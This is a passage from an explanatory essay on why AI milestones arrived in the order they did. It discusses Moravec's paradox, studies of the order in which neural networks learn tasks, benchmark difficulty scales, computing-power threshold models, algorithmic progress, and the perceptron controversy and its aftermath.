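| Hard for people | 50 tasks, such as searching the web | 150 tasks, such as predicting hit songs |

Of the tasks that are easy for humans, 75% are also easy for computers, compared with 25% of the tasks that are hard for humans, and the correlation is +0.5. If researchers ignore the two cells of 150, which contain the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the correlation becomes −1, a perfect Moravec's paradox. It is still negative if they notice one in ten of these dull tasks. Each 150 then becomes 15, so only 15 of the 65 human-easy tasks, or 23%, are easy for computers, and the correlation is −0.54.

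*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long jobs on ordinary computer software, compares difficulty for people with difficulty for AI models. Of the jobs that would take a person over two hours, 76.3% were hard for the models, meaning that five models averaged below 0.3 out of 1. The share fell to 57.4% for jobs of 30 minutes to two hours and 44.4% for shorter ones. Time is an imperfect measure of difficulty because longer jobs offer more chances to go wrong, but this trend is the opposite of what one would expect from Moravec's paradox. The short jobs may offer the paradox some support, since only 11.1% of them were easy for the models, which the paper attributes to the demands of perception and interaction.

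Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. The reasoning programs Moravec admired, such as STRIPS from the 1970s, planned how to stack blocks in tiny worlds with fixed rules, and such programs failed easily on real problems. Reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which believers in the paradox usually count as hard for computers. Narayanan suspects that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning, and that what matters is whether a program can get quick, accurate feedback on its answers. He adds that people cited computer vision as a standard example of the paradox until neural networks transformed the field in 2012 and 2013. Most of the ideas behind those networks predate *Mind Children*.

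The selection argument is a strong objection to the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers, and a weaker one to Erdil's view. Leaving tasks out of a list can create a correlation, but it cannot change which of two tasks computers mastered first. Erdil also rejects the idea that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are unrelated. He thinks the two would be correlated if natural selection had not optimised some human skills much more than others.

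Judging brightness is a problem for Erdil's theory. The skill is presumably about as old as eyesight, yet a program can do it by taking an average. Erdil would answer that evolution needs room to improve on a simple design, which he states as an assumption. But then a forecaster has to know beforehand which old skills depend on sophisticated algorithms, and that is most of what the theory was supposed to predict. This leaves a narrower claim, that among tasks people do well and researchers have found hard to program, those at which nearly everyone excels tend to be solved later.

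Computational complexity theory ranks problems without reference to people, by how quickly the work of solving them grows as they get bigger. But it does little to explain the order in which AI problems are solved. Checkers, chess and Go (under Japanese rules), when extended to boards of any size, all belong to the same class, in which the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially. Yet programs reached the milestones in these games in 1994, 1997 and 2016. Those milestones required beating people, which is very different from playing perfectly.

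### The order in which networks learn

Researchers can't rerun the history of AI, but they can train a neural network from scratch many times. If some things are harder in themselves, networks trained separately should learn them in the same order.

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of one network, each starting from different random weights, on ImageNet, the collection behind the 1,000-label photograph test. They scored each photograph by how early in training the copies got it right, and the scores from two separate groups of 13 copies had a correlation of 0.99. Networks with other designs learned in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.97 for one design and 0.87 for AlexNet, an older network that made nearly twice as many errors. The better networks first learned the photographs that AlexNet could learn, then learned others.

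The agreement was much weaker with a different kind of learner. AdaBoost is an older method that adds up many simple rules, each fitted mainly to the examples that earlier rules got wrong. On a smaller set of images, the correlation between its learning order and the networks' was only 0.35. Given image features taken from a trained network, AdaBoost became much more accurate, but the correlation fell to 0.05. Neural networks also had no common order when they learned artificial striped patches, or photographs with randomly shuffled labels. The same example could be easy in one dataset and hard in another. Difficulty in these experiments depended on both the learner and the data.

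*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain why a network's average error falls smoothly as the network grows, while particular abilities often appear suddenly. It proposes that knowledge comes in separate chunks, or quanta, which a network either has or lacks, and that the network learns them in order of how often the training data requires them.

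Suppose the *k*th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to *k*⁻⁽¹⁺ᵅ⁾, where α is positive. Once a network has learned the first *n* skills, its remaining avoidable error comes from the rarer ones. Their frequencies add up to a total roughly proportional to *n*⁻ᵅ, which is a smooth curve even though the network learns each skill in a jump. If every skill takes the same number of examples to learn, rare skills need far more data. With α = 0.4, the tenth skill needs about 25 times (10¹·⁴) as much data as the first, and the hundredth needs about 630 times as much.

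One experiment trained networks on 500 artificial tasks. In each task, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones included an odd number of ones. The tasks were designed to be equally hard and differed only in how often they appeared in the training data. Networks learned them roughly in order from the most common to the least common, and learned most of them quite suddenly. So problems can be solved in a consistent order even if none is harder in itself than the others. This supports the view that external factors determine the order, because people choose the training data.

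The evidence from real text was weaker. Michaud and colleagues sorted 10,000 of a small language model's word predictions into groups that seemed to need the same skill, then measured how quickly group size fell from the largest group to the smallest. The slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, while the theory implied −1.08. Most predictions also seemed to draw on several skills, and Michaud and colleagues accepted that skills might depend on one another.

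*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast error falls during training. It offers an alternative in which a neural network starts learning some skills as soon as it finishes learning others. With some common training methods, this alternative predicts that the tenth skill takes about ten times as long to learn as the first, while the quantization model predicts 25 times as long.

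In the most direct test, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026, *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*) followed language models from four families through training on 91 small tasks and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy. The models learned copying early, then changes such as putting words in capitals, then grammatical endings, then translation, with multi-step problems near the end. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which they learned the tasks averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64. It was 0.87 for two models from the same project, one trained on a lot of computer code and the other mainly on ordinary language. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a combined task, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters, no earlier than its components.

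So prerequisites seem to matter within a single model, though 22 exceptions are a lot for a strict rule. The agreement also depends on the standard, since the correlations dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues used a set fraction of each model's own best score as the threshold.

Chance also plays a part. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared language models that differed only in size and random starting weights. Some of the small models learned to continue a repeated sequence, and others of the same size never did. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, and larger models learned the task earlier on average. In every case the ability appeared when the model learned which earlier words to attend to. The researchers could make it appear sooner by copying those attention patterns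 into an earlier version of the same model.

They also built artificial tasks in which they could adjust how hard the right pattern was to find. Longer inputs could make a learnable task hopeless, which looks like intrinsic difficulty. But the difficulty also depended partly on which network people had chosen to build. On one of these tasks, a network with a different design learned the pattern about ten times better than the standard one.

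Researchers have not settled on what determines the order. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists possible explanations including frequency, uneven mixtures of tasks and dependence between skills. It also cites work in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

### One scale for models and tests

The same question arises with finished models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model one number for capability, *C*, and each benchmark one number for difficulty, *D*. They predicted scores with the formula

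score = σ(*s* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, *s*, controls how sharply scores rise with capability. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so on a benchmark with difficulty 2.65 and slope 2, GPT-5 would score 50% and GPT-4 about 11%.

They fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had scores on only a few of the benchmarks, but these overlapped enough to compare models that had none in common, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. The formula fits well for one so simple, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Capability also explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time.

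If the formula were exactly right, all models would reach 50% on the benchmarks in the same order, but the order could be different for another score. Suppose benchmark A has difficulty 2 and slope 1, and benchmark B has difficulty 2.3 and slope 2. Improving models reach 50% on A first. To score 80%, though, they need a capability of 3.39 on A and only 2.99 on B, so they reach 80% on B first.

The larger doubt is whether benchmarks line up on one scale because some are harder in themselves or because the models are so alike. Nearly all these models are large neural networks trained on overlapping text, and the companies that built them copy one another's methods. The scores can't show which explanation is right, because both the capability and the difficulty estimates are calculated from them.

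Ho and colleagues find signs that laboratories' choices matter. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI found that adding a second number improved the fit. He called it "Claudiness", meaning strong programming with weak vision and mathematics. These departures from a shared order are fairly small, but they come from companies using broadly the same technology.

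Whether championship chess or fluent writing is the easier problem depends on the kind of program. Deep Blue, which searched through moves, beat Kasparov but could not write a sentence. GPT-4, a language model, wrote fluent essays but would have lost badly to Deep Blue. The order in which at least these two problems were solved therefore depended on which kind of program worked first.

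## Computing power as a threshold

The kind of program that works first may depend on the computers available. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec argued that AI programs improve about as quickly as researchers get faster machines. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were those that experts had carefully optimized by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program could compare its input with many hypotheses, using more settings than a programmer could adjust, and programs that learned from examples did better.

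He saw the same change in other fields. Good programs for reading printed text appeared in the late 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and they relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, newer programs learned unusual typefaces from examples. In 1992, Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II could recognize continuous speech from any English speaker, with a vocabulary of several thousand words. It had learned from recordings of thousands of volunteers, and it ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of extra circuitry for processing sound.

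### The ladder and the flood

Moravec's fullest evidence came from thirty years of computer vision.

| Speed | What a vision program could do | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background | Early laboratory programs |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complicated grey patches | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
| 100 MIPS | Follow less predictable features, such as roads | Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's experimental self-driving vehicles |
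| 1,000 MIPS | Build a rough three-dimensional picture of the surroundings | Several programs, including Moravec's own |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Demonstrations of picking parts from a bin |

Most of this table is weak evidence. Researchers run each new program on the machines of the day, and machines keep getting faster, so later achievements would have been made on faster machines even if speed had nothing to do with them.

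The bottom row is more persuasive because the bin-picking programs worked but were slow, a problem that a faster machine would clearly solve. They took about an hour at about 10 MIPS, and the same work would take 3.6 seconds at 10,000 MIPS.

Even so, the date this implies was too early. Moravec reported that the computing power available to individual AI and robotics programs had reached 500 MIPS by 1998 and was doubling every year, which would have taken it to 10,000 MIPS in about 2002. In 2015 Amazon was still holding a public contest to find robots that could pick assorted goods off a shelf. That is harder than finding a known part, but thirteen years is a long delay if speed was the main obstacle.

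Moravec also pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computing power is like water slowly flooding the landscape. By 1998 the water had reached the foothills, and he expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

If computing power is equally available for every problem, problems are solved in order of how much they need, whatever anyone funds. This is the fixed-order view. But it predicts a particular order only if somebody estimates those needs beforehand, and Moravec made an estimate only for the whole brain. He started from the retina, which seems to detect edges and movements at a million points ten times a second. Vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would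 take 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS.

This estimate had changed considerably. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that his figure was 1 million MIPS in the 1970s and 10 million in *Mind Children*. If computing power doubles every year, a hundredfold error shifts the predicted date by nearly seven years. But if the estimate for every problem were wrong by the same factor, the order in which they are solved would not change.

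Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030, and the hardware came roughly on time. By 2022 a graphics card costing about $1,600 could do more than 100 trillion simple operations a second, about the same speed. Robots still cannot do household chores dependably, so either the brain does more than he thought or robots lacked something besides speed. The problems he placed in the foothills were also solved at different times. A program called EQP proved a conjecture in 1996 that had defeated mathematicians for sixty years, but gold-medal performance in competition mathematics came 28 years after Deep Blue's victory.

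### A simple model

Some problems can get bigger computers than others. A short formula shows how much this matters.

Let *C* be the computing power a problem requires with the methods available at the start, *b* the budget, and *M* the performance that one unit of budget buys. Machines improve by a factor *h* each year, and better methods cut the requirement by a factor *a*. After *t* years, the project has enough computing power if

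*bM* × (*ha*)ᵗ ≥ *C*.

Taking logarithms gives the date of the solution:

*t* = ln(*C*/(*bM*)) / (ln *h* + ln *a*).

Suppose *h* × *a* = 2, so that the shortfall halves every year, and *M* = 1. If each problem has a budget of 1 unit, one that requires 1,000 units is solved after 10 years and one that requires 1,000,000 after 20. If the harder problem instead gets a budget of 10,000, its shortfall is a factor of 100, and it is solved in under 7 years, before the easier one.

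Each doubling of the budget brings the solution forward by only one year in this example, so small differences in funding hardly matter. To reverse the order, the harder problem's budget must be more than 1,000 times the easier one's, because 1,000 is the ratio of their requirements. The gap between chess and photographs was almost eighteen years. To close it, relative budgets would have had to shift by a factor of roughly 4,000 if the shortfalls halved every eighteen months, or more than 200,000 if they halved every year.

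Differences this large did exist. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec estimated its power at about 3 million MIPS. That is 6,000 times the 500 MIPS available to an individual AI program in 1998. Part of the difference came from the money computer companies spent on chess because it was good publicity, but most came from chips that could only play chess. On other tasks, the machine ran at about 1,000 MIPS. In the formula, *M* was far higher for chess than for other problems.

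Without this advantage, the same methods would not have succeeded at chess until ordinary research computers reached 3 million MIPS. At Moravec's rate of one doubling a year, that would have happened in about 2010. Chess would still have come before photographs, but by around four years instead of eighteen, and it would have come after dictation instead of just before it.

The order can also change with equal budgets if methods improve at different rates. Suppose machines get 1.6 times faster each year. A problem that requires 1,000 units takes 14.7 years if its methods don't improve. A problem that requires 1,000,000 units takes 8.8 years if better methods cut its requirement to a third every year.

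The assumption of steady improvement suits some problems better than others. OpenAI's 2020 analysis of training efficiency found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on photographs fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. But it also noted that when a capability first appears, a breakthrough may have cut the resources it needs from "totally infeasible" to "merely high". Before there was a method for writing fluent essays, *C* had no sensible value, and faster machines would not have solved the problem any sooner.

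### How much of the progress came from machines

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected records from five fields to find out how much computing power contributed in practice. It fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power. The last column below gives the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

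| Field | Data | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 programs, from a period of about sixty years | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 104 results since 1990 | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Weather | US government temperature forecasts, three to seven days ahead | Error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 programs from a regular contest | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
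| Oil exploration | BP's exploratory offshore wells | Success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

The rating points are Elo points, which measure players' strength from their results against one another. A player with a 242-point lead should score about 80%. Each further 242 points takes ten times as much computing power as the last, so only exponential growth in computing power produced steady progress.

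The rows vary in quality. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable computing figures for five programs, including both versions of AlphaFold. They planned to study four oil companies but dropped three, two for lack of data and one because its records looked unreliable. They also removed the time trend from BP's success rate because the easy wells run out, so the 85% applies only to the remaining variation.

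A larger problem is that the shares count anything that improved in step with computing power. Suppose chess programs gain 30 points a year because machines double in speed every year, and another 30 because programmers find better methods. The fitted line will show 60 points per doubling, and computing power's share of the progress will come out as 100% when it caused half. Thompson and colleagues accept that their figures include the methods needed to use the extra power. For example, a forecasting program written for a coarse map of the atmosphere cannot use a supercomputer's extra power until somebody rewrites it for a finer map.

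There are good reasons to think that computing power caused some of the improvement. US forecasters test whether a machine twice as fast would help by giving a one-hour calculation two hours to run, and they use the results when they ask for money. Before the Kasparov match, the Deep Blue team estimated that a tenfold increase in speed would add 200 rating points, not much below the 242 in the table.

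Their comparison of the machines that won at chess and Go fits the threshold model surprisingly well. They estimate that AlphaGo used about 75 times as many processors as Deep Blue, each about 100 times better, for 7,500 times the computing power. That is one doubling about every eighteen months over the nineteen years between the two victories, close to the usual rate for hardware. By these figures, faster machines alone would account for the delay between chess and Go. However, the processor counts are rough, and the Go programs of 1997 would not have beaten Lee Sedol even on AlphaGo's hardware. Go programs improved greatly in 2006 with a new search method that judges a move by playing out many random games from it, and AlphaGo added neural networks. These better methods are probably one reason computing power accounts for so much less of the variation in Go.

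Studies that vary either the program or the machine while keeping the other fixed attribute a smaller share of progress to computing power. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades. Her estimates were very noisy, but they were consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress in both chess and Go. She drew on a 1970s experiment in which Ken Thompson played versions of his chess machine Belle against each other, varying only how far ahead they searched. Each extra level, which takes about six times the speed, added around 200 points until the machine reached the standard of the best programs of 1980, and less after that. Grace also warned that people tend to measure and report on problems where progress is fast, so her six domains may overstate how quickly methods improve in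 general.

### Modern chess on old machines

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked how slow a computer could be and still play as well as Kasparov when running a modern program. He took Stockfish 8, one of the strongest traditional chess programs, and limited how many positions it could examine to simulate slower and slower machines. He ran 10,000 simulated matches against other versions of it and older programs, then used old speed tests to convert the limits into MIPS.

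Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a 1994 desktop computer with a 100-megahertz Intel 486 chip (70 MIPS). Deep Blue's methods required 3 million MIPS to reach the same level, more than 40,000 times as many. Stockfish running on a 300-megahertz Pentium II from 1997 would have been about 150 points stronger than Kasparov, according to Hippke's follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*.

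In this case, people could have reached the milestone with ordinary machines if they had known how to write the program. Chess might even have come before checkers, although checkers programs would presumably have improved too. Hippke did not use a real 486, and he gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on such a machine. He also found that modern methods have less of an advantage on very slow computers, because any program can do only so much on them.

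It is less clear that anyone could have found those methods in 1994. Stockfish's developers test small changes by playing versions of the program against each other in huge numbers of games, which takes far more computing power than playing one match. Paul Christiano raised a related difficulty in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), which offered prizes for better experiments. He distinguished between progress from faster machines, from better software, and from software that is better only because it suits faster machines. An old program may have been close to the best possible for the computer its author had.

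Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) then partially tested the other direction. He set Rebel, a leading program of the 1990s, against a modern Stockfish, but Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so he could not tell how much weaker it was. He compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish instead. The older version needed 32 times the computing power to play as well as the newer one, while comparable desktop processors had become only 8 times faster. Giving the older version 8 times the power closed 30% to 50% of the gap, depending on which ratings he used. He tested only fast games, but the result is close to Grace's estimate of about half.

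If better methods contribute as much as faster machines, *a* is about equal to *h*. Of two problems with the same requirement and budget, one whose methods nobody improves then takes twice as long to solve as one that attracts good programmers. So even if hardware improves at the same rate for everyone, the order in which problems are solved can depend heavily on what people choose to work on.

### Hanson's objection

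In *Mind Children* and afterwards, Moravec argued against people he knew well, including John McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford and one of AI's founders. McCarthy thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theory, joking that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, used this disagreement to object to Moravec's choice of examples. Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought slow computers were holding them back, and had chosen problems they thought were limited by the knowledge a program had. If they were right, there was no particular reason to expect progress on those problems to follow hardware, and Moravec's examples were unrepresentative.

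Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by copying the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most of what people know how to do is unconscious, and that reproducing it would require both vast computing power and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson said this seemed to concede his point, since faster machines might not speed up acquiring that knowledge. Moravec agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if someone suddenly gave a few researchers enormous computers, but he still thought computing power determined the pace of progress under the conditions of the time.

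Later events partly supported each of them. By learning to predict text, GPT-3 acquired a great deal of knowledge that nobody had entered by hand. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have taken a 500-MIPS machine around twenty million years even if each instruction did one FLOP. For language, the shortage of knowledge became largely a shortage of computing power once there was a good way to learn from text. But the training also used hundreds of billions of words, far more than anyone had collected in 1998.

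The simplest way to add Hanson's point to the model is to give each problem two thresholds, one for computing power and one for knowledge, and to treat it as solved once both are met. Suppose problem A has enough computing power after 10 years but enough knowledge only after 25, while problem B has enough computing power after 20 years and enough knowledge after 12. B is solved first, after 20 years rather than 25, even though A lies lower in Moravec's landscape.

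Hanson also asked whose computers mattered. If progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, funders could speed up AI by firing nearly everyone and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model much like the one above. He imagined 1,000 researchers with 100-MIPS computers, a goal of 100 million MIPS, and computing prices that halve every year. They succeed in year 20. Firing half of them and doubling the computing power of the others moves success to year 19. Keeping only ten, each with a machine costing $10 million a year, moves it to year 14.

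But Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the discoveries in time. Many advances depend on luck, he wrote, and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that a complete model would have to include the number of experiments needed and how it varied with the number of researchers. If adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

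Even a large computer helps only if it suits the problem. Hanson had mentioned the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors that a few AI laboratories received. Moravec spent part of 1992 trying to fit his robot program onto one with 4,096 processors. The machine did well on calculations that fitted a simple grid, but his program had to keep lining up two different grids. He never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from the computer on his desk.

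### Methods that need large machines

The formula treats better methods and faster machines as independent, so a better method should help a small project by the same factor as a large one, but this seems to be wrong for language models.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the improvements responsible. They took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the computation. The separate gains, including the change from an older design, multiply to a 21.7-fold saving, but the measured saving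 from all of them together was only 7.9-fold.

They then compared designs at different sizes. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer, which dates from 2017 and underlies most current language models, can look back at all the earlier words directly. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a low standard of accuracy, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gave an early transformer a 352-fold advantage. That amount of computation was typical for notable models in 2023, though far less than GPT-4 used.

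The other large gain came from a better rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more training text. Researchers had followed a 2020 rule that favoured bigger models, until DeepMind showed in 2022 that both should grow equally. At small sizes the two rules give similar results, but at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP the newer one needs 3.7 times less computation. Together the two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, counted in logarithms because the factors multiply. For a project limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one A100 chip from 2020 can do in about two minutes, methods improved perhaps 20-fold over the same period, less than chips improved in a decade.

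The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size, because the 352-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million connection weights, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. Gundlach and colleagues also note that hardly anyone has studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. They did not test improvements in training data.

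Methods like these let smaller differences in budget change the order. Suppose a new design makes *X* units of computing power worth *X*¹·⁵ of the old ones. A problem that required 1,000 units now requires 100, and one that required 1,000,000 now requires 10,000. If machines double in speed each year and nothing else improves, the two are solved after about 7 and 13 years, instead of 10 and 20. The easier problem is still solved first, but the order now reverses if the harder one has a budget just over 100 times larger, compared with just over 1,000 times before.

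They are also hard to recognise in time, because a researcher with a small machine might try such a method, find that it barely helps or even does worse, and drop it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on computing power can therefore stop people from discovering better methods as well as from using them. A field with a few large computers might find a method that a field with many small ones would miss.

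The rate of improvement, *a*, also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large transformers, all with one further improvement that doubles their efficiency. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant when measured against ordinary transformers. Anyone who uses the formula to forecast a date therefore has to check that the past rate of improvement came from new ideas and not just from running an old idea on bigger machines.

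*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, one of two papers from 2026 that build on this work, treats the gains as a steeper relation between computing power and performance, so better methods raise the value of large training runs by a larger factor than that of small ones. It adds that a leading company may keep its methods secret, in which case *a* differs between laboratories even when they work on the same problem.

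*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better methods raise performance only if there is enough computing power to use them. It also offers another explanation for what Gundlach and colleagues found. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large machines *because* their machines were getting larger. Had computing budgets stayed flat after 2012, researchers would have had more reason to look for methods that work well on small machines, and some of those methods might have helped with problems that never attracted a large budget.

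## Why neural networks had to wait

Neural networks gained more from large machines than most methods did, but those machines took decades to arrive. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described an early neural network, the perceptron, in 1958. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto entered the network now known as AlexNet in the ImageNet photograph contest. Their entry, which averaged several networks, missed 15.3% of the photographs when allowed five guesses for each. A single network missed about 18%, and the runner-up, which used older methods, missed 26.2%. Within a few years nearly everyone in computer vision had switched to neural networks.

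Seven of the twelve milestones relied on neural networks, so whatever caused this 54-year wait probably shaped much of the order. Researchers may have lacked the right ideas, funders may have given up too early, or the computers may have been unsuitable. The dates help distinguish between these explanations.

| Year | Kind | What became available |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Method | The perceptron, with a rule for training one layer of weights |
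| About 1980 | Method | Convolution, which applies the same small detectors all over an image |
| 1986 | Method | Backpropagation, now widely known |
| 1989 | Method | A convolutional network, trained with backpropagation, that read handwritten digits |
| 1998 | Data | MNIST, a public collection with 60,000 training digits |
| 2007 | Machines | Nvidia's CUDA software, for using graphics chips on general calculations |
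| 2010 | Data | The ImageNet contest, with 1.2 million labelled training photographs |
| 2012 | Method | Dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network memorises less |

Most of the methods existed by 1989, but the training photographs and suitable chips came about twenty years later. Missing ideas could therefore explain much of the delay from 1958 to 1989, but rather less of the delay from 1989 to 2012.

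### What Minsky and Papert proved

A perceptron switches on if the weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold. In Rosenblatt's machine, the weights were electrical dials turned by motors (LeCun 2019, *Deep Learning Hardware*). The training rule adjusts the weights after each mistake and always finds weights that work if any exist.

For some tasks, none do. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT analysed these limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The simplest example is exclusive-or, where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Let the weights be *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *t*. The perceptron then has to meet four conditions:

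- With neither input on, the total is 0 and the output must be off, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- With only the first on, the output must be on, so *w*₁ > *t*.
- With only the second on, it must also be on, so *w*₂ > *t*.
- With both on, it must be off, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than *t*. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no amount of training can find values that satisfy all four.

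The book's main theorems covered a stronger machine, which first passes the image through a layer of fixed detectors and then weighs their outputs. Telling whether an odd number of points is lit requires at least one detector connected to every point in the image. Exclusive-or is the same task with two points. Telling whether a figure is all in one piece requires detectors connected to more and more points as images get larger. As *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017) explains, a perceptron with enough detectors can perform any classification, so the theorems are about how much machinery a task needs. One detector for each possible image would be enough, but a black-and-white grid of 20 by 20 points has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible images, or about 10¹²⁰.

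None of this ruled out networks that learn their own detectors. A network with one extra layer can easily compute exclusive-or. One unit detects whether either input is on, another detects whether both are, and the output switches on when the first unit is on and the second is off. But the extra layer was hard to train. Backpropagation depends on how a small change in a weight affects the error, and a small change usually has no effect on a unit that jumps from off to on. Later networks used units whose output changes gradually.

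Most chapters of Minsky and Papert's book concern what perceptrons can represent, and only two study learning, according to Liu's *Reading Perceptron Book*. Minsky and Papert gave their opinion on networks with more layers, an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject it. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. Many readers treated the opinion as a proven result. For example, according to the university course text *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, nobody knew an efficient way to train such networks in 1969, and readers took this to mean that none existed.

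### How the controversy ended

The usual story, repeated in IISc Connect's *The Perceptron*, is that the book set off a long break in neural network research and a fall in its funding. Olazaran (1996) argues in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* that people came to read the proofs as the end of neural networks largely because a rival approach, symbolic AI, had become established. Symbolic AI gives programs explicit facts and rules, and by then it had its own leaders and its own way of distributing money. Researchers who worked on neural networks saw the meaning of the proofs as more open. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the official history.

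The timing fits his account fairly well. Olazaran's *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993) describes how the dispute ended for three groups, two of which had largely turned to other work before 1969. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had not found a good way to train several layers and switched to filtering signals for communications. The group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute had started building Shakey, a robot that planned its actions with symbolic AI. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

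The US Navy had supported the perceptron since July 1957, according to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron*. But from the early 1960s, the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), put much larger sums into symbolic AI. Olazaran quotes Marvin Denicoff, who directed information sciences at the Navy's research office, on this gap, according to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*. Papert's ironic 1988 essay, *One AI or Many*, retells the affair as a version of Snow White, in which symbolic AI grows jealous of her sister, neural network research, over "Lord DARPA's research funds" and sends Minsky and Papert as the huntsmen.

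The book was only part of the reason neural networks lost support. Whether more money would have made much difference depends on what researchers could have done with the machines of the time.

### A 1989 network, run again

Karpathy (2022) rebuilt the digit-reading network that Yann LeCun and colleagues trained at Bell Laboratories in 1989, then tried to improve it with what he knew 33 years later. The network was tiny, with 9,760 weights, and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

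The original images used for LeCun's network seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST to the same size. LeCun's network had got 5.0% of its test digits wrong, and Karpathy's copy got 4.1% wrong. He then changed the copy step by step.

| Change, each added to the ones before | Test errors, out of 2,007 |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| A modern way of scoring mistakes | 87 |
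| A modern rule for adjusting the weights | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one point, with longer training | 43 |
| Dropout and a simpler kind of unit, with still longer training | 32 |
| About seven times as many training images | 24 |

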